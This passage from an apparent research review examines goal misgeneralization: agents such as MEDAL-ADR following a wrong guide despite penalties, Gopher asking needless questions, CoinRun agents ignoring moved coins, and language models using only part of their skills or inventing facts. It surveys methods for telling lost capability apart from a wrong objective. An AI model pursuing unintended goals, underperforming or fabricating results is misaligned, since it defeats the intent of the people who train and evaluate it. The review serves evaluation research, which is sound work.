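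The second explanation requires the agent to have a very strong expectation that the guide is right. Suppose it has learned odds of a million to one in the guide's favor, and that an agent following a right guide still gets a penalty on one visit in 20 through its own mistakes. If following a wrong guide brings a penalty on every visit, each penalty divides the odds by 20, and the fifth takes them below even. At the expert bot's pace, five penalties would take about a quarter of a training episode.

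These numbers are invented, but they show that an agent with ordinary strong trust in its guide would soon lose it. Trust could last if the task prior gave bad guides a probability of zero or close to it, which is roughly what the agent would learn from its training episodes. A penalty in training almost always meant that the agent had copied the guide badly, and the sensible response was to copy it more carefully. An agent that learned this would respond to the penalties from following a bad guide by following it more closely, which would be a correct use of the evidence by the standards of training.

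The mix of guides in training should therefore matter a lot. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used an earlier gridworld version of the task, and found that learners trained alongside imperfect experts still did better than learners trained alone. So bad advice doesn't necessarily ruin training, though the result doesn't show that those learners could recognize it.

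Shah and colleagues give the third explanation, listing the misgeneralized goal as imitating the demonstration. Training provided little evidence against this goal, because the demonstrated path was nearly always a good one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* contains a general result of this kind. Let returns run from 0 to 1, and let pursuing the proxy be optimal in all but a share $\alpha$ of training situations, where it can do badly. Let $\varepsilon$ be how far short of the best average score training may stop. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is good enough for training to stop. This result fits MEDAL-ADR only approximately, because the bot takes slightly inefficient routes, so copying it exactly always scores slightly below the optimum.

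The fourth explanation, inability to explore, has some direct support, since the agent cannot solve the task without a bot. But an agent that detected that the guide was wrong could stop entering spheres. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent with no expert, it learned to avoid the spheres. Inability to explore explains why MEDAL-ADR doesn't find the right order, but it explains why the agent keeps following a wrong one only if following is also its default when it has no better plan.

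### What each explanation predicts

If the guide leaves, an agent that ignores penalties should repeat the wrong path from memory. An agent that trusts the guide should also repeat it at first, then change course as the penalties mount, unless its trust is close to absolute. An agent that has learned the path is wrong but cannot explore should avoid the spheres or wander. If following is the objective, the result depends on what "following" means. An agent whose objective is to stay near the guide has nothing left to pursue, while one whose objective is to reproduce the guide's path will repeat it.

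The agent repeated the path. This counts against the explanation that its goal is to stay close to its partner, and against the simplest version of the explanation that it can't explore. It doesn't help much in judging the other explanations. The evidence is also fairly thin, because Bhoopchand and colleagues illustrate the behavior with a plot of a single episode.

In a longer episode, an agent that ignores penalties or has following as its objective should keep following the guide and incurring penalties at the same rate. An agent that merely trusts the guide too much should eventually give up on it, and a longer episode would give it more time to do so. An agent that cannot explore would not find the order even with more time.

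The partner would have to stay throughout this test, because otherwise fading memory could look like a change of mind. In a separate recall test, a good guide left after the first of ten 900-step trials. The agent kept scoring well for several trials, even though its training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps.

Showing the right order is the most informative of the three changes, especially if the guide goes back to the wrong order afterwards. All four explanations predict that the agent will take up the right order when it sees it. They differ on what happens next:

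- An agent that ignores penalties will follow the guide back to the wrong order, because it has no record of which order paid.
- An agent whose objective is following will also go back.
- An agent that trusts the guide too much now has a run of rewards to compare with the penalties. It should stay with the right order, or at least return to it sooner, unless it still puts every penalty down to its own copying.
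- An agent that only lacked a way to explore should keep the right order, since it no longer needs to find one.

Neither paper reports this test. It would separate the explanations into two pairs, but it would not distinguish an agent that ignores penalties from one whose objective is to follow the guide. Behavior alone cannot separate some explanations of this kind.

### Verdicts under the three definitions

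The agents-and-devices definition compares objectives with fixed rules, while Shah and colleagues consider what a system could do after quick tuning. Friedl and colleagues require optimal behavior, first for the intended utility and then for another. MEDAL-ADR was not exactly optimal in training, so the last column of the table allows for some regret.

| Explanation | Agents and devices | Quick tuning | Optimal for another utility, with some regret allowed |
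|---|---|---|---|
| It ignores the penalties | Goal misgeneralization | Depends on whether quick tuning can teach it to use penalties and explore | Goal misgeneralization |
| It trusts the guide too much | Goal misgeneralization, though the intended objective may predict the behavior too | Goal misgeneralization if lowering its trust is quick and it can then find the order | Goal misgeneralization |
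| Following is its objective | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization if quick tuning can redirect it to the right order | Goal misgeneralization |
| It cannot explore | Goal misgeneralization | Capability misgeneralization, unless exploring is quick to teach | Goal misgeneralization |

Only the quick-tuning definition distinguishes between the four explanations, because the other two definitions look only at what the agent does. All four explain the same behavior, in which the agent competently follows a partner through a landscape full of obstacles. Under the agents-and-devices definition, describing the behavior this way assumes that "reproduce the partner's path" has a reasonable prior weight and that no simple device rule predicts the path equally well.

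The agents-and-devices definition classifies excessive trust as goal misgeneralization because the reward is low and the behavior is goal-directed. This is odd, because an observer could model the agent as wanting to visit the spheres in the right order and being almost certain that guides are right. That model predicts very well that the agent will keep following the bad guide, so the intended objective could be the best candidate for the behavioral objective. It would be more accurate to say that the agent has the right objective and a bad task prior.

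The quick-tuning definition raises a different problem. Shah and colleagues list two capabilities for this example, traversing the environment and imitating another agent. The intended goal here requires an agent to find the order when its guide is wrong, and neither capability would let it do that. To apply their definition, they would need to show that quick tuning brings this ability out. Since the original training took more than 300 hours, a few hours of practice with bad guides would be a fair test. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a variety of experts, but as a remedy for future agents rather than a test of this one.

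More than one explanation may be true. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) notes that, in real settings, a wrong goal may often lead to a capability failure. An agent that always follows gets little practice at finding an order on its own, so an objective of following could explain why MEDAL-ADR never learned to explore.

It is therefore reasonable to call this goal misgeneralization if the term means that the agent competently does something other than the intended task. The published tests do not show that following the guide is the agent's objective in any stronger sense, because the results fit about equally well with an agent that never learned that a penalty is evidence of a bad guide.

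### A language model that asks "What's 6?"

*Goal Misgeneralization* also includes a case where the learning happens entirely within a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten short example dialogues. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as $x + y - 3$. The computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer.

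They then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number, and measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer. The model asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6", it answered 8.

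Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The results with one unknown rule out a rule of always asking two questions, which would also have fitted all ten examples. They also count against a general preference for asking questions, since the model didn't ask extra ones when there were unknowns to ask about. That preference was the original idea behind the experiment. In the discussion of *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the paper, one of the researchers recalls wondering whether a model might learn to value gathering information for its own sake.

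Gopher may have misread the prompt, or it may have adopted an objective from it. The task could be read as "ask about each unknown" or as "ask about each unknown, but always ask at least once". All ten dialogues fit both readings perfectly, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds between the two. Only the instructions at the top of the prompt favor the first reading, since they mention expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". If the model gave those words too little weight, it made a mistake in task inference.

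It is hard to say what adopting an objective would add to this. In MEDAL-ADR, an objective of following the guide would be stored in the weights and could persist despite any amount of contrary experience within an episode. Whatever Gopher learned from ten dialogues exists only in its activations while it processes the prompt. One more example, with no unknowns and an immediate answer, would probably stop the needless questions whether they came from a misreading or an adopted objective.

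The definition used by Shah and colleagues doesn't require a choice between the two. Under it, rewriting the prompt counts as quick tuning, and a model that answers 8 as soon as it is given "6" can clearly do this sum, so the failure is goal misgeneralization. The agents-and-devices comparison could well favor describing the model as a device, because "start with a question" is a short rule that predicts the first reply without assuming a goal.

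It is also unclear whether the model failed. Gopher was trained to predict text, and after ten dialogues in which the computer's first reply is a question, another question is a reasonable prediction. Asking one is a failure only relative to the task the researchers meant the prompt to specify.

Both cases date from 2022. The two tests of a misled MEDAL-ADR used the same agent, so neither independently replicates the other, and the Gopher experiment covers one model and one kind of prompt. The cases also don't show how common such failures are, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization. According to the same discussion, the Gopher idea worked immediately but others did not. In one attempt, a language model summarizing essays sometimes made up facts, and the researchers left this example out of the paper because the model seemed to be behaving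 strangely rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

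## Testing whether the competence is still there

MEDAL-ADR follows a bad guide skillfully, but that doesn't show whether it could do the intended task, which was to find the right order. To do that, a learned learner has to be able to work out which task it is in and carry that task out. If it has lost either ability, the failure is at least partly one of capability. If it has both and still does something else, the evaluator should look at its objective instead.

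Most of the measurements below come from language models, which are learned learners only in the broad sense. One comes from an ordinary agent, and another from simulated environments with no trained agent.

### Quick tuning on a fixed budget

*Goal Misgeneralization* defines a learner as capable of a task if it can be quickly tuned to do it well. An evaluator can test for this by tuning the failing learner a little on the shifted task and giving an untrained network of the same design the same tuning. A learner that has kept its competence should reach a good score long before the untrained network does, even if its objective is wrong, because the tuning only has to redirect skills it already has. A learner that has lost its competence should improve at about the same rate as the untrained network.

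With a learned learner, extra examples can count as either tuning or experience, so the verdict can depend on how many the evaluator allows. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, work out how quickly examples should settle which task a prompt is about. They treat a language model as roughly Bayesian over the tasks in its pretraining data. If the intended task $t^*$ is among those tasks, then for a large enough number of examples $N$,

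$$\left| M(y \mid z_N) - p(y \mid x, t^*) \right| \leq \beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon_M.$$

Here $M(y \mid z_N)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer $y$ after a prompt with $N$ examples, and $p(y \mid x, t^*)$ is the correct probability of that answer to the question $x$. The rate $\alpha$ depends on how well each example separates the intended task from its closest competitor. The constant $\beta$ combines all the terms that don't grow with $N$, and $\varepsilon_M$ is the model's departure from the Bayesian ideal.

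An unfamiliar instruction can point the model to the wrong task. One example is a user of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply", when the model has mostly met the word in code, where it means "undo". Tong and colleagues show that if the prompt uses one such instruction throughout, it adds a fixed cost and the examples still win at an exponential rate. (This needs a further assumption about how the model extends what it has learned to wording it never saw paired with the task.)

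Suppose, using invented numbers, that an instruction favors the wrong task by 100 to 1 and each example favors the right one by 3 to 1. After $N$ examples, the odds in favor of the right task are $3^N/100$, which gives it a probability of 8% after two examples, 71% after five and 98.5% after eight. An evaluator will therefore see the model do the wrong task if they allow two examples, but not if they allow eight.

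If the evaluator chooses the number after seeing the results, either verdict is available. The budget therefore has to be fixed beforehand, and it has to cover more than the number of examples:

- The kind of example matters, because some examples carry no information about the point in dispute. Ten more dialogues like Gopher's, each with two unknowns, would not have told it what to do when there were none.
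- The wording matters too. If every example carries its own unfamiliar label, Tong and colleagues find that the cost can grow with the number of examples, so adding more may not help.
- Each attempt at a better prompt uses up some of the budget. Trying fifty prompts and reporting the best one is a search, and the search may be doing some of the learner's work.
- The evaluator needs a pass mark, and test tasks that played no part in the tuning.

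One workable convention is to count everything within a normal training episode as operation and only changes to the weights as tuning. The bandit network would then play its full 100 pulls with frozen weights. If it failed, the evaluator could train it for, say, 200 more episodes, 1% of the original 20,000. A language model has no standard episode length, so it makes more sense to report its score at several prompt lengths chosen in advance.

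Shah and colleagues call the question of what quick tuning can achieve "thorny", and for Alice's flight-booking assistant they assume an answer. Another of their examples shows how much depends on the threshold for quick tuning. In it, an ordinary agent that never stops training earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most copies of its environment. It then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

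They describe the deforestation as goal misgeneralization. More training brought out the intended behavior, but so slowly that the deforestation would count as a capability failure under a strict limit on further training. The delay may understate what the agent could do, since an agent with no trees left has very little to learn from. In other runs, trees could not grow back once they were all gone, and the agent still cut down every one. No amount of tuning in the deforested environment would have helped, so a fair test has to tune the agent in a fresh copy of the environment.

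The test can also wrongly suggest that the learner still has the competence, because tuning may teach a skill that wasn't there. If the untrained network improves almost as fast as the learner, the skill probably came from the tuning.

### Identifying the rule and carrying it out

A failing score doesn't show whether the learner misidentified the task, but an evaluator can ask a language model to state the task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *ICLWorld* for AI agents that operate computers and simulated robots.

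The benchmark has 160 tasks, 110 on computers and 50 with a two-armed robot. Each combines a goal with an arbitrary rule for reaching it. In one task, the agent has to rewrite three customers' notification drafts, and the rule specifies which letters to capitalize. Every task comes in three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules, so an agent that acts on a fixed habit can satisfy at most one of the rules. The agent gets the rule either as text or as a video of a person applying it, and a program checks the final state of the files, messages or objects. A person completed every version through the same interface, so all of them are possible.

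After the agent has studied the rule and before it acts, the researchers use a separate branch of the session to ask it a multiple-choice question about the rule. The answer never reaches the session in which the agent acts.

A learner that can't infer the task should answer wrongly and then fail. One that infers the task but can't carry it out should answer correctly, attempt the rule and fail. A learner with a different objective might also answer correctly, but it should then do something else competently. The answers therefore show whether the learner inferred the task, but only the failed runs can show whether it lacked skill or was pursuing a different objective.

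Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on 54 of the tasks with three models, using video rules. On computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly but succeeded on 57.7% of the matching runs. On robot tasks, it answered 98.0% correctly but succeeded on 19.6%. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash answered every robot question correctly but succeeded on 5.9% of the runs.

Across computer and robot tasks combined, the models identified the rule but failed to complete the task in 53% to 69% of cases. GPT-6 Astra falls below that range on computer tasks alone, where the gap between correct answers and successful runs is about 40 percentage points. The models succeeded after a wrong answer in at most 6% of cases.

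The failed runs on the robot tasks point to a lack of skill. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of them. In one, it had to load four blocks into a box in a particular color order. It answered the question correctly and started with the right block, but the block didn't settle into its slot. After several attempts to pick it up again, the agent stopped and reported that it could not correct the position, with no sign of a competing objective.

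The computer tasks are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra solved 48.6% of them under each of two rule versions and 75.7% under the third, but only 37.8% under all three. Some of the differences seem to come from habit. In the number puzzle 2048, models did far better when the rule was to merge as many tiles as possible or to maximize the score, which are common aims of the game, than when it was to keep the largest tile in a corner. Failures counted as "identified but not executed" can have different causes. A model that can state the corner rule but plays for points may be following an objective carried over from training, while one that tries to keep the tile in the corner but loses control of the board lacks skill.

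A correct answer may also overstate what the agent had worked out for itself. Recognizing the right rule among several options is easier than coming up with it, and the agent doesn't see the options in the session where it acts. An agent may work out the rule and still fail the run, because a run counts as a success only if the agent finishes the whole job, and in many tasks the rule is one step in a long workflow. Across the full benchmark, 26.9% of GPT-6 Astra's failed computer runs earned partial credit for getting some of the rule-related work right.

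The choice of test situation can also make copying look like competence. On 13 easy computer tasks, the four weaker of the six models in the main study succeeded 84.6% of the time when tested in the same situation they had watched on video, but only 46.2% of the time on a new instance of the same task. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded every time in the demonstrated situation, and 84.6% and 92.3% of the time, respectively, on the new instance. An evaluator who used only the demonstrated situation would have credited the weaker models with rules they had largely not learned.

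### Old context against new evidence

Sometimes the task changes partway through an episode, and the learner carries on as before. It may be unable to use the new evidence, or the old evidence may outweigh it. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt to changing tasks with frozen weights, uses "context inertia" to mean that a long history delays the response to new rewards. The survey proposes a test that keeps the evidence from after the change fixed and varies the amount of context from before it.

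A bandit example shows what this can reveal. Suppose a learner assumes that payouts never change within an episode, as they never did in the bandit network's training. Lever A pays out on 80% of pulls at first, then drops to 20%. The learner makes ten more pulls of lever A and wins twice. Starting from a uniform prior, its best estimate of the payout is the number of wins plus 1, divided by the number of pulls plus 2:

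| Pulls of lever A before the change | Estimate after the same ten new pulls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| 10 | 11/22 = 0.50 |
| 90 | 75/102 = 0.74 |

If the learner has learned that lever B yields 0.6, it will switch to lever B in the first two cases and stay with lever A in the last. The new evidence is the same in every case. The learner can use that evidence and still pursues reward, but it weights old pulls as heavily as new ones.

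Other hypotheses predict different patterns. A learner that can't use new evidence, or whose wrong objective is fixed in its weights, should make the same mistake even with little old context. A learner that detects the change should choose correctly even with a lot of it. If that learner has only lost the ability to carry out its choice, its attempts should shift to the new task even though its score doesn't improve.

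To measure the shift, Run and Ding compare the learner's action probabilities for the same observation $o$ under two different contexts, $C$ and $C'$:

$$\Delta_{\text{ctx}} = D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o, C) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o, C')\big).$$

Here $D$ is any standard distance between probability distributions, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its weights $\theta$ held fixed. A large value of $D$ shows only that context affects behavior, so the test also requires the learner to do better when its context contains better evidence about the current task.

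A learner that forgets everything after a few steps would easily pass the inertia test. Run and Ding recommend also testing a case where old context becomes useful again, such as a return to the original task. A learner that passes both tests is probably judging which evidence still applies.

The test can miss intact competence, because an evaluator can remove old context but not the task prior. A learner whose training had given it a Beta(73,19) prior for lever A would reach the same estimate of 0.74 after the ten new pulls, even with no old pulls. It would appear to ignore evidence, when it actually needs more evidence to overcome a strong expectation. Something similar could apply to MEDAL-ADR. The anti-expert was wrong from the start, so nothing earlier in the episode could have given the agent reason to trust it. If the agent keeps following it out of trust, that trust must come from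 training.

Another approach is to tell the learner what the task is. If it then succeeds, it had kept the ability to carry out the task and had failed to infer it. If it still fails, it may lack the skill or be pursuing something else. ICLWorld allows this comparison, because the same tasks were run with no rule, with the rule stated in text and with the rule shown in a video. These are the success rates for one rule version on the 54-task subset:

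| Model | Computer: no rule | Computer: text | Computer: video | Robot: no rule | Robot: text | Robot: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 67.6% | 75.7% | 0% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7% | 24.3% | 8.1% | 0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |

Telling GPT-6 Astra the rule didn't help it, which is consistent with its near-perfect answers to the rule questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved nine of the 37 computer tasks when told the rule and three when it had to infer the rule from a video, so at least some of its failures came from not inferring the rule. The 28 tasks it failed even when told the rule need another explanation. These numbers are small, but DeepSeek also did better with text across all 110 computer tasks (23.6% against 14.5%).

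Telling a learner about a change doesn't always make the task easier. A learner that never trained with explicit task descriptions may ignore them, and the bandit network has no input for one. An instruction can also mislead, as "revert" does. Run and Ding point out that a learner that succeeds only when someone announces each change mostly demonstrates an ability to follow descriptions, which leaves open whether it could have noticed the change itself.

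### Comparing the score with what the skills allow

A learner can have every skill a task needs and not use them fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by testing the skills separately, working out the score they should allow and comparing it with the actual score:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{skills}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

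$S$ is the model's average score on the whole task, and $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from acting at random. $S_{\text{skills}}$ is the best average score that any policy with the model's level of skill could get. A value of 1 means the model uses its skills fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A model with poor skills can still reach a value of 1 if it uses them fully.

The tasks involve stacking three to five blocks, with heights drawn at random between 5 and 10 cm. The Information Gathering task is a small case of inferring something hidden from experience. The model isn't given the heights and has to build the tallest two-block tower it can. It can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

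To find the average tower height that a model's measuring skill allows, Everitt and colleagues asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding recorded errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that appeared tallest. With five blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring skill allowed 17.2 cm and its towers averaged 16.1 cm, it would have gained 1.1 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.2 cm, for a score of 0.5.

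Three other tasks needed more skills. In Cognitive Effort, the model knew the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the towers. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was a 20% chance that a Wikipedia excerpt would appear as a distraction. In the Combined task, the model also had to work without being given the heights.

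If a model lacks a skill, the score its skills allow should be low and GD should stay near 1. If it has the skills but is pursuing something else, such as a quick finish, GD should fall. GD could also fall because the model can't combine skills that it has separately.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not use their skills fully, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers.

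In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Two readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference far smaller than the typical error of about 1 cm. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and it was able to, but it went ahead without them and built a suboptimal arrangement.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. A sentence of encouragement is about the quickest form of tuning, so the improvement is evidence that the model had some skill it wasn't using. Even with encouragement, it scored well below what its skills allowed.

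The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also holds back on the subtasks, its skill looks worse than it is and its GD score is too high. The method also assumes that the model can see how the subtasks fit together. The researchers checked the logs and found that it nearly always could, but in three of the four tasks they had to prompt the models not to settle for their first idea. They also excluded reasoning models, which often invented the environment's responses. The results therefore describe a particular group of models from early 2025 and are weak evidence about the agents in ICLWorld.

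A low score doesn't identify a rival objective either. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers or finish quickly, and both aims would conflict with careful measurement.

The ratio is misleading when the learner's skills allow a score only slightly above that of random play. In the anti-expert test, an agent that can't find the order by itself could still enter one sphere, earn a point and stop. If random play averaged 0.5 and following the bad guide lost 20 points, MEDAL-ADR's GD would be −20.5/0.5, or −41, mostly because the denominator is so small. Reporting the three scores (−20, 0.5 and 1) would be more useful. They would show that MEDAL-ADR did much worse than its skills allowed, even if those skills didn't include exploration.

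### Does the shifted task require inference?

All of this assumes that a learner has to infer something to succeed at the shifted task. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, show that this can be false even when the designers vary the task on purpose. In one of their environments, an agent moves around a small grid while a hidden wind pushes it toward one side. The wind differs between episodes, but knowing it adds little to a prediction of the next step once the agent is at a wall. If the agent drifted there, its position already reveals the wind's direction, and if it is moving along the wall, the wind can't push it any further.

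Their measure, predictive headroom, is the amount by which revealing the hidden parameter $\theta$ would improve the best prediction of the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(T_\theta(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, \bar{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \right].$$

$T_\theta$ gives the next-state probabilities when $\theta$ is known. $\bar{T}$ is their average over $\theta$, with each value weighted by its probability given $s$ and $a$. Suppose one wind always pushes the agent left and another always pushes it right. If both are equally likely given the current position, the headroom is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If one is 95% likely, the headroom drops to 0.20.

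Smirnov and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes of random actions in each environment. They first measured how much the hidden parameter affects the next step across a standard set of states. They then measured the effect in the states the agent visited, before and after taking into account what each state reveals about the parameter:

| Environment | Standard states | Visited states | Visited states, using what they reveal |
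|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pushes the agent | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Actions fail at a hidden rate | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| A hidden corner attracts the agent | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The last column shows the headroom, which is low in all three environments for different reasons. The hidden failure rate barely changes what happens next. The wind and the attracting corner change it a lot, but their effects accumulate in the agent's position and speed, so a predictor with no memory can infer them from the current state.

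A learner that has lost its ability to infer tasks could therefore still do well in any of these environments, so success in them is no evidence that the ability survived. If a learner fails in one of them, losing that ability is unlikely to be the main reason. To test inference, the evaluator needs a version with more headroom. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps, with the wind unchanged, raised headroom from 0.078 to 0.723. A learner with a working memory could still infer the wind from earlier steps, but one that relied on its position could not. In the environment with the attracting corner, moving the agent without also resetting its speed raised headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143, because the speed still revealed the corner.

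The measure has limits as a test of what an agent needs. The actions were random, and a trained agent would visit different states. The measure also covers only one step of prediction, and a fact that hardly affects the next step can matter a lot to a longer plan. The reward rule never changes in these environments, but in a bandit or MEDAL-ADR the hidden part of the task is what earns reward, so the calculation would have to predict rewards as well.

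A simpler check is to withhold the information and see whether the learner succeeds anyway. In ICLWorld, success without the rule was between 2.7% and 8.1% on computer tasks and zero on robot tasks, so nearly all the tasks depend on the rule. One exception was a task about merging conflicting records. Because the workspace contained a file of timestamps, all three models kept the newer value of each field, which happened to be the rule. Passing that task is therefore not evidence that a model learned anything from its instructions.

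## Testing whether the behavior serves a stable objective

A learned learner that stays competent but does the wrong thing may have a wrong objective. Skilled movement doesn't prove this, because a fixed routine can look just as skilled. Even a score far below random, like MEDAL-ADR's with the bad guide, shows only that something steers the agent toward penalties. To attribute an objective, an evaluator has to change the situation so that rival objectives would lead to different actions, then check whether one of them keeps predicting what the learner does.

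The experiments on moved coins, rival goals and consistent preferences all used ordinary game-playing agents without memory, which are not learned learners. An evaluator therefore has to redesign each test somewhat before running it on a learned learner.

### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random accessible places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

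Langosco and colleagues classified failures by outcome. If an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, they called it a capability failure, and if it missed the coin but reached the end, they called it goal misgeneralization. This rule is much easier to apply than the agents-and-devices measure. However, they counted capability failures on the training levels and goal failures on the levels with moved coins, so their capability figure can't show whether the shift also made agents die more often. It probably didn't, since only the coin had moved, but with a bigger shift an evaluator should count both outcomes on the same shifted levels.

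An agent running to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often a policy would collect a coin it couldn't see. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than such a policy would. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and raising that share reduced it further. This shows that agents of this design can learn to go for the coin, but these were new agents with different training, so it doesn't show that quick tuning would have redirected the original ones.

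The original agents may barely have registered the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent on the usual levels and gave it an expert helper trained on levels with moved coins. They then trained controllers to decide when to hand over to the helper. A controller given the screen image handed over 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the agent's internal features handed over 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and tended to do so near ledges.

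Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect. Coins often sat on ledges, so a controller that asked for help at every ledge gained little from detecting a faint trace of the coin. The accidental-contact comparison also suggests that the coin had some influence. But if the agent barely detects coins, it isn't choosing the end of the level over the coin. It is like Alice's flight-booking assistant, which had no feature for daytime flights. Under the outcome rule, this still counts as goal misgeneralization.

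To repeat the test on a learned learner, an evaluator needs episodes that contain something to learn. An episode could consist of ten CoinRun levels, with memory carrying over between them. In training, two objects always sit at the right end of each level, and the one that gives reward changes from episode to episode. At test, with the weights frozen, the learner plays five normal levels to find out which object gives reward. The evaluator then moves that object to the middle of the remaining five levels and counts deaths, successes and arrivals at the end without reward. A learner that is only slow to notice the change should improve over those five levels, while one with a fixed objective or routine should not.

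The 2% result would also need careful interpretation. Suppose the rewarded object is in the middle throughout 2% of training episodes, giving the learner a 2% prior for the shifted task. If unrewarded arrivals happen on one normal level in 20 and on every shifted level, the first such arrival raises the probability of a shift to 29% and the second to 89%. Moving the object in a random 2% of levels instead would give the learner no such pattern to detect.

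### Making two objectives compete

Running to the end of a CoinRun level is consistent with at least two objectives, moving right and reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these objectives by letting the agent pass through the wall.

The agents' training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current screen. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere and peaked just before the wall. The coin had no discernible effect on it. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic rated most highly, it would have stopped just before the wall or come back, but it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

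This is strong evidence that reaching the wall is not the agent's behavioral objective. It also shows that an agent's value estimate can be a poor guide to what it pursues. The two can differ because the critic, which produces the estimate, guides training but takes no part in choosing actions afterwards. However, the test can't distinguish an objective of moving right from a routine of pressing right and jumping at obstacles.

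The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line both visible. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. This suggests it preferred color to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. If the line and the gem disappeared independently of each other, an agent with no preference that went to whatever it could see would pick the gem about 65% of the time. The 89% is well above that, so the preference was probably real, but the test exaggerated it.

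They rebuilt the test in a 5-by-5 maze with pure colors and no dead ends, where both shapes stayed visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes, and tested each one on the same 1,000 mazes. They measured competence separately from preference, by episode length. Trained agents took an average of 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random agents. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of trials already counted as a full preference for it.

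Most of the agents kept their competence and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. Given a green line and the gem, an agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would choose the line, and one that used the red channel would choose the gem. In a follow-up with black backgrounds, an agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its choices between the gem and a red line. This supports the explanation but leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned the shape.

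The original conclusion that the agent prefers color to shape relied on the experimenters' categories, but for many agents the relevant feature was a color channel. The preference can also vary between agents trained in the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, again changing only the seed, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Test results for one network may therefore not apply to a copy retrained in exactly the same way.

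For a learned learner, each episode of the maze version could begin with five mazes that reward one object, and that object would differ between training episodes. At test, the first five mazes would reward a yellow line. The learner would then choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and the evaluator would withhold the reward so that the learner couldn't learn from the choice. The evaluator should repeat this with every pairing of colors, in networks trained from many seeds, and check that both objects remain recognizable after the picture is shrunk.

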